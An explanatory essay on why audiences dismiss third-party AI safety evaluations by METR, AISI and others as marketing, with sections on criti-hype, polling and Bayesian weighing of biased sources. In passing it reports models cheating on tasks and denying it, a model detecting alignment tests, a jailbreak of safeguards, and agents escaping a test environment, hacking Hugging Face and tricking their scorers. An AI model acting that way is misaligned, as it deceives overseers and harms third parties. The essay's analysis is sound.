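# Why audiences discount third-party AI safety findings as marketing

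## Who tests AI systems, and what it means to discount a finding

Third-party AI safety findings are the results that organisations publish after testing another company's AI systems. Most of the argument about them concerns frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable AI models. Some readers take the findings as evidence about those models, and others take them as publicity for the labs.

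One test from June 2026 drew both responses. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimated how long a task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure but more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) reported the gap as news about the model and the test. The security blog flyingpenguin, in *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, accused METR of selling an old failure as new and said that any assessment that isn't independent should circulate only as "a marketing and sales brochure".

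The hours refer to human working time. METR estimates how long people need for each task, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls that length the model's time horizon. The 270-hour figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

### What an evaluation measures

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations operating them. Testers usually give a model a batch of tasks and score what it does. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its earlier steps and lets it retry after a mistake. It also depends on the budget the testers set, usually in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. *A shared playbook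 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

Many evaluations test whether a model can do a particular task. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model. Three completed attacks are enough to show that Mythos can do it under those conditions, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that a model lacks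 an ability. Mythos failed on a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, and AISI drew no firm conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment.

Other evaluations test whether a model tends to misbehave without being asked to. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI gave cyber tasks to five frontier models to see whether they would cheat. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked. Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The evaluator Apollo Research checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment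 in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI's playbook sets out what testers need to report for claims about abilities, safeguards and comparisons between models, but a footnote leaves the testing of tendencies to further work.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks that a lab puts around a model, and testers assess them by attacking them. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A result like this can quickly become outdated because the lab may fix the flaw the following week.

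Critics can more easily dismiss a finding as advertising when it demonstrates an ability, because a model that can take over a network, for example, is plainly a powerful product. Findings that a safeguard failed or that a model habitually cheats are harder to read as a sales pitch, although some critics still read them that way.

### Who does the testing

In ordinary product testing, the maker is the first party, the customer is the second, and a third party is anyone else. Frontier labs run many first-party tests, and critics have long objected to relying on them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Second-party tests, which a business runs when deciding whether to buy, seldom come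 up in the public debate. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have inside access, but their conflict of interest makes their statements less credible, while outsiders may be more credible but often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three ways OpenAI uses outside testers. Outside teams may run their own tests on a model before its release, review the methods of a test OpenAI ran itself, or, if they are specialists in a field such as biology, try the model on their own problems and fill in a survey. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI chose the review of methods because the experiments needed computing infrastructure that few outsiders have. Readers therefore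 need to know which kind of "external testing" a lab used, since the term can mean an independent measurement or an independent opinion on the lab's own measurement.

Outsiders also test AI systems without a commission, mostly products that anyone can use. Governments fall between commissioned and independent testers because they choose their own questions but need a lab's consent to examine an unreleased model. Anthropic reportedly declined to give AISI access to a later model, Mythos 5.1 (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

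All of these outsiders count as third-party evaluators here, whoever asked for the work. The term means only that the tester is neither the maker nor the buyer. Accounting has finer distinctions. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, explains that the international assurance standard ISAE 3000 distinguishes the party responsible for the thing being tested, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who vouches for the result and the people who rely on it.

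Three evaluators come up often. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Donations fund METR, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them. Apollo Research says in *About Apollo* that it looks for scheming, meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. It now also offers a tool for monitoring agents. AISI is part of the British government and has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

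Readers often credit these organisations with more authority than they have. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and also worked with Anthropic's Claude, and many people took it for an auditor. In 2024 METR published a correction saying that it had audited neither model and had never meant to claim that it provided oversight. The work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody had formally committed to using the results in release decisions. It could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

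Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They propose four levels of assurance for AI and place the best current practice at the lowest, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company supplies. Only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They also use an accounting term, the expectations gap, for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. The gap was even wider for METR's early work, because it was not an audit. Someone who took it for a certificate of safety could easily feel cheated on learning about the confidentiality agreements, and dismiss the measurements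 as well.

Evaluators usually cannot make a company act, either. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly credited the finding with prompting a specific, proportionate response. That count misses problems that developers fixed quietly. Brundage and colleagues mention some that AISI and its American counterpart found before release.

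### Discounting, dismissal and three objections

To discount a finding is to give it less weight because of who reports it or how it is reported. This can be reasonable. Someone who learns that METR depends on the labs for access may want a second tester's result before relying on METR's. To dismiss a finding is to give it no weight because of who reports it, without examining the evidence.

Some readers also dismiss AI news in general as marketing. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *A big week for AI denialism*, Platformer collected dismissive replies from readers, including "This is basically a marketing pitch for their models". The columnist answered that OpenAI had lost control of its models, had failed to notice for several days and now had law enforcement involved. The columnist also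 disclosed having a fiancé who works at Anthropic. Rejecting the column for that reason alone would dismiss its argument without answering it, and the label "denialism" can be used to dismiss critics in the same way.

The flyingpenguin post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives reasons for dismissing the result, but it does not separate three objections that call for different evidence: that the source has a motive, that the test is poor, and that the result does not matter in practice.

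The blog argues that labs gain by presenting a familiar flaw as a startling new one, and that METR gains a permanent role when it concludes that proper validation needs deep access to a lab's systems. If both claims are true, readers have reason to seek confirmation from someone without the same stake, but they still don't know whether 11.3 hours is a good estimate. An evaluator trying to flatter OpenAI would be unlikely to have published the 11.3-hour figure alongside the 270-hour one, or to have warned that the larger figure was unreliable. This is evidence against the charge that METR was flattering OpenAI, but not against the suspicion that it was arguing for its own importance.

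Some objections concern the test itself. According to flyingpenguin, the score depends on the harness and the budget, so it describes a procedure and not a fixed property of the model. The score does depend on both, as AISI and OpenAI acknowledge, and the objection does not assume bad faith. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly argues that many of METR's tasks are too unlike real work for readers to rely on the time horizons. It credits the researchers with listing the differences themselves, including that a computer can score every task and that no task involves dealing with other agents. An independent evaluator can still run a bad test, and disclosing its funding will not improve the test.

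The remaining objection is that a finding can be true and still matter little. Flyingpenguin traces machines' gaming of targets to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and concludes that METR has found nothing new. The history is right, but an old fault can do more damage in a more capable machine. AISI gave a better example of the objection when it described the limits of its own test. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI wrote that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. A reader can therefore accept all of AISI's numbers and still doubt that Mythos poses much danger to a large bank.

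When critics raise all three at once, an evaluator who answers one seems to be dodging the others. Mixing them can also help the critics, because a sound point about method starts to look like proof of a bad motive.

### A lab's warning and an outsider's finding

In much of the dispute, people also treat a lab's warning that its own product is dangerous and an outsider's test findings as the same kind of statement. The lab is describing something it sells. The outsider may be wrong or compromised, but the findings come from someone other than the lab and usually rest on different evidence.

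The reception of Mythos shows how easily people mix criticism of a model's publicity with claims about its abilities. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that "they're convincing a lot of people" that the model was a leap forward, and said that many smaller models were just as capable. The complaint is about publicity, but the claim about smaller models can be tested. AISI's results count against it to some extent, since none of the other models in its comparison finished the network attack. They do not settle it, because AISI did not test every smaller model or every skill that matters in hacking. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *That Mythos moment* that AISI's task was to measure whether the model marked a real step up, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The trade publication Computing blurred that distinction in *Claude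 Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* by presenting the institute's measurement as a warning, which put AISI in much the same role as the lab.

At least three different authors published accounts of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face, the victim, published its account on July 16, five days before OpenAI's announcement, and didn't name OpenAI. Alderson cites this in *The first known runaway AI agent* as one reason to doubt that the affair was a stunt. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, however, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Readers can agree with him about the announcement and still accept that the attack took place.

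The outside investigation came in August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that agents had spent days working on ways to trick the software that scored them. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI but not the investigators, saying the company had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

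Not every reader will manage that, and the labs' own practices make it harder. OpenAI, for example, includes summaries of outside tests in its system cards, the reports a lab publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks. So a reader may well first see an outsider's finding in a document the developer wrote.

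## The argument that warnings about AI are advertising

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology while condemning the technology. Some people who dismiss AI warnings as marketing now use the word, although Vinsel was complaining about a technology's critics, not its sellers.

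Vinsel's essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, criticised academics, journalists and film-makers who write or make films against technology. He argued that they accept the future described in start-ups' press releases, including how powerful the technology will be, and change only the judgement from good to bad. Two of his examples were Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which both describe companies such as Facebook and Google as able to predict and steer what their users do. The companies tell advertisers much the same thing, and Vinsel objected that the critics repeated it without good evidence that the targeting worked so well.

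The writer Cory Doctorow took up the word "criti-hype" the same year. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how Doctorow has since mocked the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors, meaning the claim that Meta's technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. On this view, a critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is helping Zuckerberg raise money.

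A warning can serve as advertising even when the critic sincerely believes it. Zuboff may believe everything in her book and still help Facebook by overestimating what the company can do. Vinsel wanted critics to check whether a technology does what its makers claim before basing an argument on it.

The term "criti-hype" later came to refer to the companies' claims rather than their critics'. Vinsel appeared on a Vice podcast episode, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, whose introduction lists social media, biogenetics and AI as things that could ruin us all and adds that this is "what people tell you when they're selling something". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an October essay for the British campaign Pull The Plug, defined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This definition leaves out the outside critic, and Jones blames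 people for making a claim for gain rather than, as Vinsel did, for failing to check one.

METR or AISI would be guilty of criti-hype in Vinsel's sense if it repeated a lab's claims about a model, but when it tests those claims, it does what he asked critics to do. Testing is a weaker defence against Jones's charge, because a result that confirms a company's warning could help the company as much as the warning did.

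### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

The charge that AI companies advertise by frightening people reached a very large audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and he accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". He expected readers to dismiss the posts as advertising, and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the posts had 169 million views by September 13.

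Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post, which came weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate "fear marketing". People who had read the same post therefore disagreed about whether it had helped or hurt Anthropic.

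Others thought Coxon was selling a policy. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* (2026) described a clear "pitch" for governments to regulate AI, at home and internationally, and to slow it down. Jones complained that Coxon had given few details of how AI would wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would. That objection doesn't depend on Coxon's motives. But Jones went too far in saying that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Axios listed AI's growing ability to speed up AI research among the past year's large advances.

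Coxon had little to gain from promoting Anthropic. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested. His posts also called both of his former employers irresponsible. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and, as paddo pointed out, published a plan to keep building. A suspicious reader could believe Coxon was honest and still think Anthropic had made use of his warning.

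From September 13 to 15, the London polling company Public First asked 2,064 American adults, in a poll for Politico, about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of the respondents said these leaders believe what they say, while 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the sceptics "a loud minority". That seems fair, although these figures imply that roughly a quarter of respondents gave neither answer.

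The poll was about company leaders, so it doesn't show how many people would say the same about a test by METR or AISI. It also presented sincere belief and marketing as alternatives, though a company can both believe a warning and profit from it.

### Danger as a sign of power

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three suspected motives for AI companies' warnings: danger makes the product look powerful, talk of extinction takes attention away from harms such as plagiarism and water use, and fear leads to rules that favour a few big companies. He calls all three stories "clearly false". The evidence against them is uneven, and only some of it concerns the companies' intentions; the rest concerns the effects of their warnings.

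In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that warnings of danger help sell AI. He says AI is so expensive, and its business model so speculative, that companies must present it as the most powerful technology in history to justify the money. A system powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also handle routine work such as answering customers' emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering going public at valuations of around a trillion dollars or more, so the audience for this message would include investors.

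Investors and customers may react differently to warnings about AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) judged in March that calling AI dangerous suggests only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising but frightens consumers. It cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September, before the public warnings from Anthropic staff, the labs were "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI. In the Politico poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. When they had to choose, 48% wanted development paused and 31% wanted it to continue. Support for a pause was 58% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% among Donald Trump's voters. If the warnings are meant as advertising to the general public,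 many of the people who believe them want AI development to stop.

Serazio's own research also offers some evidence against the idea that fear wins customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear sold subscriptions, the companies would probably use some of it in their paid advertising.

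The argument is more plausible for investors, who might pay more for shares in a company whose product sounds world-changing. But this is reasoning about what should attract investors, and a high valuation after a warning would not confirm it, because they could also value Anthropic highly for what its models already do.

### Distraction from present harms

The second suspicion is easier to test. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a complaint that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. People who suspect a corporate plot add that AI companies bring up extinction to draw attention away from copyright, bias or pollution. Both claims assume that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about present harms.

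Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered them by recording their plans before collecting the data, so that they could not quietly choose a more convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines. Some presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others described its immediate effects on society, such as bias in AI systems, and others stressed its possible benefits. If extinction talk is a distraction, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered concern about the immediate harms.

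Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not change their concern about current harms. Participants were still much more concerned about immediate risks than about extinction.

The experiments are large and the result is clear, but reading a few headlines in a survey is a much weaker experience than years of news coverage. The design also measures individuals' worries. A person can have two at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple story about individuals. It leaves open whether extinction talk shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues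 that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

Vinsel has made a similar complaint about researchers. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a page from an American education policy centre, describes a 2024 essay in which he criticised academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology and then study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and is not currently harming anyone. An evaluator who spends a year measuring whether models could escape human control might face the same criticism, even if the measurements were flawless, because the year could have been better spent on something else.

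Polls suggest that talk of extinction has not crowded out the public's other worries. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but much more worried about people using AI to harm others. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented an earlier poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. That poll ended in early June, three months before Coxon's posts, so the 6% figure may have risen. Still, it shows that people can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without considering it a top issue.

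### Rules that favour incumbents

Alexander says the most popular story is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. New rules usually bring fixed costs, such as lawyers, tests and reports, which a trillion-dollar company can pay more easily than a start-up can. Jones mentions this suspicion too. Compulsory outside testing could be one of these costs, which helps explain why some critics see evaluators as part of the scheme.

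Critics with different politics share this worry. Noah (2026), in the left-leaning New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, said that Trump was a fool to think AI needs no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not supply the solution. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Both arguments could hold even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, because someone who truly believes in extinction risk may ask for a rule that happens to ruin the company's smaller rivals.

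There is some evidence that the largest companies want to help set the rules. The week after Coxon resigned, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. Companies that know a technology well can legitimately contribute to its standards, but they also have an interest in what those standards require. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which a body run by three of those companies might not provide.

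The call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. Amodei published an essay that month asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. A slowdown would delay the better models these companies hope to sell, but it could also protect their lead if the rules held back competitors who were catching up. One would expect the same proposal from a frightened executive or a calculating one, so it is weak evidence of motive.

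Of the arguments about the three motives, this one is the strongest, at least as a warning about consequences. A reader can judge whether a particular rule would favour large companies from what it requires, without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Alexander's evidence is mostly about sincerity, and it is strong on that subject. He first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*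 (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. If the warnings were a sales technique, people with something to sell should give them more often than everyone else, and Alexander says they do not.

Some of Alexander's examples are less independent of AI companies than the survey is. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to speak about the danger. Alexander also lists Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, among those who left the labs, but Christiano joined OpenAI's board on September 9, five weeks before Alexander's post. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried,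 so not everyone with an AI company to promote predicts doom.

Karpf (2026) gives a better answer in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He agrees that the people at the labs believe what they say and that this "isn't just marketing hype". But he sees no reason for the rest of us to believe them just because they are sincere, and says that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. If he is right, warnings from a lab and a nonprofit may reflect one opinion shared within a single social circle. The argument is weaker against the survey, because authors at the big AI conferences are a far larger and more mixed group.

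Alexander's second point is that AI company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a 62-page discussion of AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that would work with an international body, and later told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money.

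These records make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Anthropic's models. They are weaker evidence of why Anthropic publicises those fears now. Executives do not publicise all their sincere beliefs, and Alexander himself notes that the warnings have recently become more dire. Someone who thinks AI will be enormously powerful also has more reason than most people to start an AI company, so sincere belief and financial interest would tend to go together. The company may not have a single motive either, since in Hedley's story two people there heard the same proposal and one was apparently thinking about safety while the other was thinking about money.

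His third point is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The polls largely support this for the general public. The warnings are also politically risky for any company hoping for light regulation, since Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed a ban on superintelligence. But a company could still adopt a foolish plan, and the warnings might appeal to investors even if they failed with voters.

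Serazio can accept nearly all of this. He writes that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that the worries of Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This form of the argument is the hardest to refute because it doesn't depend on a plot, so Alexander's evidence about what Amodei believed in 2013 doesn't count against it. Its weakness is that, once intention no longer matters, any statement that makes a product look powerful counts as advertising, even a true one. AISI's report that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack made Anthropic's model look powerful, but an inaccurate report would have done the same.

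### From a company's warning to an outsider's measurement

A claim that profits the company making it may still be true, but the profit is a reason to check it. Customers and investors who hear from Anthropic that its model is dangerously good at hacking should want someone else to test the model. A third-party evaluator can do that, and it would be odd to ignore the result because of the company's motive.

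Some warnings can't be checked this way. Hubinger's extinction estimate of more than 10% is a judgement about something that has never happened, and no evaluator can run an experiment to confirm it. But testers can find out by trying whether a model can take over a particular simulated network, or whether it cheats when a task is too hard. Believing that the extinction estimates are wildly inflated is therefore not, by itself, a reason to doubt AISI's results on Mythos, and those results do little to support the 10% figure.

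A report that only restated Anthropic's claims in more worried language would be criti-hype in Vinsel's sense. To judge an evaluator's report, the reader therefore needs to know whether the evaluator ran the model or relied on the company's account of it, and whether the test could have produced a result unfavorable to the company. AISI's tests of Mythos do well on both points.

The marketing argument could also be made about the opposite result. If AISI had found Mythos unable to attack anything, Anthropic could have told banks and governments that its model was safe to buy. If a finding of danger advertises the model's power, then the company can gain from either result, and readers cannot use that gain to judge which finding is correct.

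## How people weigh a report from a source with a stake

A reader can learn something even from a source with a motive to mislead. How much they learn depends on how likely the source would have been to publish the same report if it were false.

### The arithmetic of suspicion

Suppose an evaluator tests models for a dangerous ability, and reports finding it 80% of the time when a model has it and 10% of the time when a model doesn't. A report of the ability is then eight times as likely if the model has it as if it doesn't. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for METR or AISI.

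Before reading the report, our reader puts the chance of danger at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 8 here. The odds become 8 to 4, so the reader should now put the chance of danger at 67%.

Now suppose the reader suspects the evaluator of slant, a tendency to report one result whatever the tests show. Let q stand for the probability that the evaluator would have reported danger regardless. The likelihood ratio becomes:

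(0.8(1 − q) + q) / (0.1(1 − q) + q)

The numerator is the probability of a danger report when the danger is real, either because the evaluator is honest and the test detects it or because the evaluator is slanted and reports it anyway. The denominator is the probability of a danger report when there is no danger. If q is 0.2, the ratio falls from 8 to 3, and the reader should put the probability of danger at 43%. If q is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.6, and that probability should be 29%.

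Even at q = 0.5, readers should be more worried than they were before the report. Their estimate should stay at 20% only if q is 1. Someone who dismisses a report because of its source is in effect claiming certainty that the source would have reported danger no matter what, and a motive isn't enough to establish that.

A more accurate test adds little to the credibility of an evaluator whom readers suspect of bias. If the test never made a mistake and q stayed at 0.2, the likelihood ratio would be 5 and the reader's confidence would rise to 56%. If the test stayed imperfect but q fell to 0.1, the reader's confidence would rise to 52%. Such an evaluator may therefore gain as much from removing reasons for suspicion as from spending years improving the test.

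Confirmation from another evaluator can help more if the two have no common reason to be slanted. At q = 0.2, a second report of danger from an evaluator whose slant, if any, is independent of the first's multiplies the odds by 3 again and raises the reader's estimate from 43% to 69%. Suppose instead that the two share a funder or a social circle, so that either both are slanted or neither is. Both will then report danger with probability 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 = 0.712 if the danger is real, and 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 = 0.208 if it is not. The second report raises the estimate only to 46%, and a third report of danger from the same circle would lower it to 43% again. Three honest tests that each miss a real danger a fifth of the time will all detect it only about half the time, so unanimous agreement becomes evidence of slant.

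People seem to reason in roughly this way without calculating. A Macmillan social psychology textbook cites research by Goethals and Nelson (1973) on whose agreement makes people more confident. People similar to us have more influence on matters of taste, but people unlike us have more influence on matters of fact, because someone similar may have picked up the same faulty information.

Suspecting an evaluator of alarmism is no reason to doubt a reassuring report from it. An evaluator determined to report danger would not have published one, so the report must reflect what the test showed. The reader's probability of danger should fall from 20% to 5% whatever the value of q, just as it would with a trusted evaluator. In the formula, slant reduces the probability of a reassuring report by the same factor whether or not the danger is real, so the factor cancels out. Readers can make this update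 only if the evaluator publishes its reassuring results.

Many readers suspect that an evaluator might exaggerate danger to seem important and might also play it down to keep a lab's goodwill. If a reader starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of danger and each slant has a probability of 0.2, a report of danger should raise the estimate to 40%, while a reassuring report should lower it only to 10%. The table gives the estimate the reader should reach in each case.

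| Slant the reader suspects | After a report of danger | After a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 5% |
| Toward danger, probability 0.2 | 43% | 5% |
| Toward danger, probability 0.5 | 29% | 5% |
| Toward safety, probability 0.2 | 67% | 9% |
| Both ways, probability 0.2 each | 40% | 10% |

The calculation assumes an evaluator is either wholly honest or wholly slanted. Real evaluators are more likely to slant their findings a little, for example by choosing which tests to run or which result to put in the headline. Readers also have to guess q, and reasonable people can guess differently.

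### Speaking against one's interest

If people reason this way, a source should persuade them more when it says something they would not expect given its interests. Social psychologists have tested this since the 1960s. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had participants read an interview in which either a criminal or a respected public official argued about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the official when both argued for stronger courts.

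Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied what listeners were thinking when they discounted a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could clean up quickly and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

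The lawyer's background could suggest a knowledge bias, meaning that he believed what he said but had a distorted picture of the facts. His audience could suggest a reporting bias, meaning that he was telling them what they wanted to hear. Only participants who suspected a reporting bias doubted his sincerity, but both groups found him less persuasive than a speaker whose position they had not expected.

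Much of the argument about AI warnings concerns which of these biases is at work. People who call a warning marketing allege a reporting bias. Karpf thinks the people at the labs are sincere but could still be wrong, which would be a knowledge bias. The arithmetic is the same for both, because q is the chance of a danger report regardless of the test, whether the cause is greed or conviction, but the remedies differ. Publishing the raw data makes it harder to misreport a result on purpose. A sincere evaluator with a distorted view, however, may have chosen the wrong test, and someone with a different background is more likely to notice.

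Wood then ran a follow-up with 288 female psychology students. They read two interviews with a fictional student. In the first he gave his views on free speech, and in the second he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the opposite side from the reader. When his position went against his earlier views, readers rated him less biased and thought that factual evidence had influenced him more. According to the discussion section, he was also more persuasive in that case, but the effect on opinions was weak, and one sentence in the results section states the opposite. Readers also remembered fewer of his arguments when he surprised them than when they knew nothing about his background. If this holds generally, a surprising source gains trust partly because people check its reasoning less.

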